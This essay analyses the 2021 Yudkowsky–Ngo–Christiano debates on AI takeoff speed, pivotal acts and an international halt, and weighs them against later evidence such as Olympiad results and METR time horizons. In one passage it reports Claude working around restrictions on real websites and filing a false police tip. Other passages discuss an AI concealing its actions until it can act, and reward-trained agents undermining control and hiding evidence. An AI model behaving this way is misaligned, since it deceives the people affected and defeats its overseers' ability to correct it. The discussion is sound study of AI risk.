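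The way AI reached its current abilities fits Yudkowsky's views less well. In the debate with Shah, he doubted that language models trained on text and human feedback would learn to reason in writing well enough to design interesting new things before another kind of AI ended the world. Leading language models now solve very hard problems by reasoning in writing. However, he did say that fairly small design changes might change his assessment, and developers have since added a great deal of training on tasks with checkable answers.

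Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives Yudkowsky's case more support. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Working around restrictions looks a lot like Yudkowsky's example of a person who meets a regulation and finds a way around it, and Claude did not need a grand goal of its own to do this.

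Ngo can point out that these systems could do valuable work and that their misbehaviour did little damage. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ngo had also predicted that people would find more compelling examples of misalignment before any catastrophe, and that these would strengthen the case for taking it seriously. So far he seems right about the order of events, while the behaviour is closer to what Yudkowsky described. The police complained that the false tip took two months to detect and report, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from small failures.

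### Pivotal acts or a halt

Yudkowsky thought that even in the best case, only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and that one of them had to use that time for a pivotal act. His stock example in the logs is building microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He doesn't propose doing this, and thinks other acts would be easier to align, but the example illustrates how much power he thinks is necessary.

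Ngo objected that this framing "builds in doom by default". He expected a period in which AI made the world much richer and governments took AGI far more seriously, which would leave room for less drastic measures. AI might help monitor AGI projects so well that the US and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might help produce demonstrations of the danger that would scare leaders into slowing down.

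Yudkowsky said that no government would accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuading leaders would take superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align in an AI. The second argument overlooks that a demonstration can persuade people because it is true. Anthropic's report, for example, did not manipulate anyone.

They also disagreed about governments. Ngo thought it likely that society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as it had into fighting COVID. Yudkowsky thought a government like the American one would probably prepare no better for AI than it had for pandemics before 2020. He also thought a ban on AI would be much harder than the ban on chemical weapons, because many countries profit from AI chips, and he expected that enforcing it would take threats of force against former allies.

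Carl Shulman agreed that it would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. He guessed that if the world lost that capacity, rebuilding it would take more than two years but less than ten. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and became slightly less pessimistic about controlling chips.

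Yudkowsky now calls for an international halt, including in his 2025 book with Soares. In 2021 he wrote that the necessary shift in opinion was not going to happen.

Elverlin's written views support a halt more than a pivotal act. He believes that delaying AI by five years would cut existential risk by something like 10 percentage points, though he didn't explain how he reached that estimate. The benefit would depend largely on how people used the time. Ngo would expect them to learn a lot from studying useful systems, while Yudkowsky doubts that many of those lessons would apply to much stronger systems.

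Elverlin has also written that choosing an acceptable probability of doom means choosing how many people one would kill in expectation, and that a million and a billion are both monstrous answers. He thinks nobody may unilaterally gamble with everyone's lives. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's standard for success, an AGI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky would reply that everyone dies otherwise, but that is a much weaker defense if a halt is possible.

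PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, has been criticised for having the usual weaknesses of lobbying organisations. Elverlin agreed that such lobbying is hard, that the other side probably has far more money, and that nobody knows what an extra dollar achieves. He still thought the potential impact easily outweighed the poor odds. On his estimate of what a delay is worth, a campaign with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a five-year delay would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is about 800,000 lives in expectation. This calculation leaves out the chance that the campaign backfires, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. Elverlin would also welcome a second organisation with more experienced people, and thought it might do better.

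He is much less keen on evaluations of what AI models can do. He described the leading companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing", and argued that nobody can draw conclusions relevant to a decision from tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure skill at hacking and at AI research. Another score won't affect the decision of someone who already wants to stop, but a halt needs the agreement of people who haven't made up their minds, and some of them may want to see the scores. Ngo's hopes also depend on somebody noticing when a useful system is becoming dangerous. Anthropic did change its practice after findings from its evaluations and internal use, although it was responding to Claude's behavior rather than to a capability score.

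## The debate with Paul Christiano over how fast AI will advance

Christiano expected AI to advance gradually, which would give people more time to notice that a useful system is becoming dangerous. He had given his reasons in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed objections to the essay in the chat as he read it. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued about it on and off until late November.

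Christiano's case rests on how people usually develop technology. Early versions of an invention work badly but are often useful for something, so people pay for them, and the money attracts competitors who make many small improvements. By the time the technology changes the world, a crowded industry has already found the easy gains, and anyone in it rarely gets far ahead. If somebody can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that developers essentially had the technology for AGI already, in systems like GPT-3, and would scale it up over the coming decades.

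Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that.

### The doubling test

Christiano proposed an economic test, predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He put world growth in 2021 at 3–4% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 20 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of growth far beyond anything on record before growth becomes explosive.

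Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought laws and bureaucracy already blocked most ways of getting richer, so better technology would not raise output much. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day but then have to wait for permission to sell it. He imagined that the company whose AI ends the world could also have built a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and computers, and that every country was unlikely to refuse these improvements.

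The test is awkward as a bet because Yudkowsky can't win until the world ends. But he said that growth of 10% a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. Neither doubling has happened yet, so the test provides no evidence against either of them so far.

### Chimpanzees and nuclear piles

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small change in a technology can make an enormous difference to what it does. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact. His other example is a nuclear pile. If each round of fission causes 0.999 times as many fissions in the next, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 rounds, but if the figure is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He thinks an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

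An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities improve smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it is certain it can hide everything, and then act. People therefore can't use smooth trends in output or test scores to predict when the dangerous moment will come, unless they already know which point on the graph corresponds to it.

Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage. He also argued that an AI that can improve itself explosively in a month will exist before one that can do it in a day, so the slower explosion will come first. Total progress is the work people do plus the work AI does. When AI's share overtakes the human share, progress should accelerate quickly, but there is no reason to expect a jump from nothing.

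This is a good answer to the nuclear analogy, because human researchers already keep AI progress going and AI would be adding to it. It answers the chimpanzee comparison less well, because developers who select for usefulness can still come across a design that suddenly works in many more areas than the last one. Human evolution shows that such designs exist, but not how likely an industry with many competitors is to miss all the intermediate designs.

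### The quarrel over AlphaGo

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, should have surprised people who believed in smooth progress. Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and looked at the numbers.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, a stone being a unit of handicap used to offset a difference in skill. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. The first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional, about four years later, was four or five stones better, which is close to the trend. DeepMind's next major version gained another eight stones or so. Christiano estimated that this version was 3,200 points above the 2012 programs in Elo rating, another measure of skill. Programs had usually gained about 200 points a year, so that would be 16 years of progress in roughly five. After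 allowing for hardware and for measurements that overstated the gain, he estimated that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend, up from his first guess of five or six.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that Go had broken its trend. Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go until DeepMind put a large team on it. He expected such jumps to become much rarer as stakes and spending rose. He also conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI advanced the way Go had, takeoff would be extremely fast.

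So they disagreed about where AGI would come from. Yudkowsky thought it might come from a neglected corner of AI, however much companies spent elsewhere, much as the Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to the money spent on other kinds of travel. In November 2021 he pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, and called its type of system the central contemporary approach to AGI. Christiano thought the Atari result mattered little to the economy. He said that anything leading to world-changing AI would have more work behind it than the language models of 2021. So far he has been right, since today's most capable systems grew out of language models, the busiest part of the field.

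### What gradual progress would buy

A gradual takeoff would give researchers weaker systems to learn from and let governments see AI do alarming things while they can still respond. Ngo's hope that early systems will do much of the alignment research also depends on a period when those systems are useful and people are still in charge.

Christiano does not think gradual progress makes AI safe. He told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to worry about alignment has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff makes early preparation more valuable.

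Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the warnings. He compared the warnings to COVID, which spread in fairly predictable waves while governments kept to their usual procedures and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. If a weak AI learned to avoid whatever its operators objected to, he expected the operators to congratulate themselves on how well it behaved. This is a strong point about institutions, but a long series of warnings would still give people more chances than a single warning would, and Christiano said he cared a lot about even the last six months.

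### Elverlin and matrix multiplication

Elverlin's group discussed *Takeoff Speeds* when it came out, and he published his slides, a recording and notes. The notes are the best guide to his opinion of the dispute, although they predate the 2021 logs. The group liked the essay "quite a lot" and found more new ideas in it than they had expected. They complained that Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff combined how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress is smooth around the human level, and whether the takeoff happens in one place. A takeoff can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, since an industry with many competitors might improve smoothly and still go from human level to superintelligence within months.

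Elverlin also challenges Christiano's answer about chimpanzees in the notes. He thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein made the same point better, because both are human and Christiano's remarks about what evolution selected for may not apply to them. The gap does suggest that small differences between brains can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI developers will cross it. Go programs, for example, took years to get from good amateur play to champion level.

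Christiano had asked for a historical example of an insight that suddenly made an impossible problem easy. Elverlin offered matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers. In a video called "If AGI was Matrix Multiplication", he described four insights that cut the time for one calculation from a decade to a year, then to a day, then to a second.

Christiano objected that the first famous shortcut, Strassen's algorithm, is slower than the textbook method on every matrix that people could handle in the 1970s, and that its gains are still small. The arithmetic supports him. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications where the textbook uses eight, and it can repeat the saving each time it splits a grid into smaller ones. On a grid with about a thousand rows, it needs roughly a quarter as many multiplications, but more additions. Elverlin replied that another of his insights, splitting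 the work efficiently between many computers, is in everyday use. That is true, but splitting the work doesn't reduce it, so this isn't quite what Christiano had asked for.

Elverlin's better argument was that the breakthrough in matrix multiplication was not especially impressive, yet improvements of that moderate size to the first AGI algorithm would be enough for an intelligence explosion. He admitted that histories of algorithms favour the dramatic cases.

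Elverlin ended up on the faster side. He wrote that if one starts out expecting a "quite fast" takeoff, the arguments together push towards a "very fast" one. He called this a personal interpretation that he had not formalised. It needs more work, because if the arguments are good evidence for a fast takeoff, they should also move people who start out expecting a slow one.

### The Olympiad forecasts

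Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because each thought his view fitted the present. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had vindicated him without saying beforehand what he expected. In November 2021 they found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

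In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), its model worked under exam conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

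Yudkowsky's forecast was better by a factor of two, because he had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold. By a simple rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano at first recommended this rule, then withdrew the recommendation because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's 92% for that outcome would have beaten Yudkowsky's 84% by a factor of only about 1.1. Both had also considered gold unlikely.

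Luck also contributed to the gold-medal result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam that year had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was extremely hard. The same systems might have missed gold on a more typical exam.

The result is also weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had noted in advance that few people had invested in theorem proving, so he would learn little about crowded fields from a surprise there. Yet he also said that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a large change for evidence he considered so limited.

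### Time horizons

When Christiano suggested in 2021 that one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the vertical axis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed an answer in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then found each model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

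In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. METR reported in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had earlier estimated that it doubled every seven months, about threefold a year. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at tenfold and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

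Christiano can fairly claim that AI has improved in measurable steps and was useful long before it could do everything. He also expected progress to accelerate once AI began to speed up AI research, though that may not be what caused the acceleration. The forum post links the acceleration to developers putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

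The graph is less useful for assessing Yudkowsky's worry. Nobody knows how many hours of skilled work correspond to the ability to take over, or whether hours are the right unit. If takeover needs a horizon of about a year of full-time work (2,000 hours), the present trend would reach that in a little under two years. If it needs some other ability, the curve could stay smooth until a takeover happens.

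### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he warned of a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these figures were subjective and meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

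He thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. In the six months after that, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

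Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. It isn't obvious that he has abandoned that belief, because he always expected AI research to accelerate sharply near the end. But a takeover by late 2029 would fit badly with his economic test. To complete a four-year doubling by then, the world economy would have to grow by about 25% a year from now on, assuming it grew 3% over the past year.

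Elverlin was unhappy about the appointment. He wrote that taking such a position "risks being net-negative" without some sign that the board and the committee act as a check on OpenAI, and he asked whether Christiano had reason to believe that they would. When someone offered an answer, Elverlin said it was fully compatible with the board being a rubber stamp and Sam Altman, the chief executive, holding the power in practice.

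Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that he could offer the committee expertise at a critical moment. He said he was not endorsing or criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

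Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and even stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The nonprofit's board can also replace every director of the company. But a veto over releases may come too late if the danger arises while OpenAI is training a model or using it internally, and a board may never use its powers. Christiano wrote that the other members take the risks seriously, which is encouraging but doesn't answer Elverlin's question. A better answer would be a case in which the committee stopped something OpenAI's management wanted to do.
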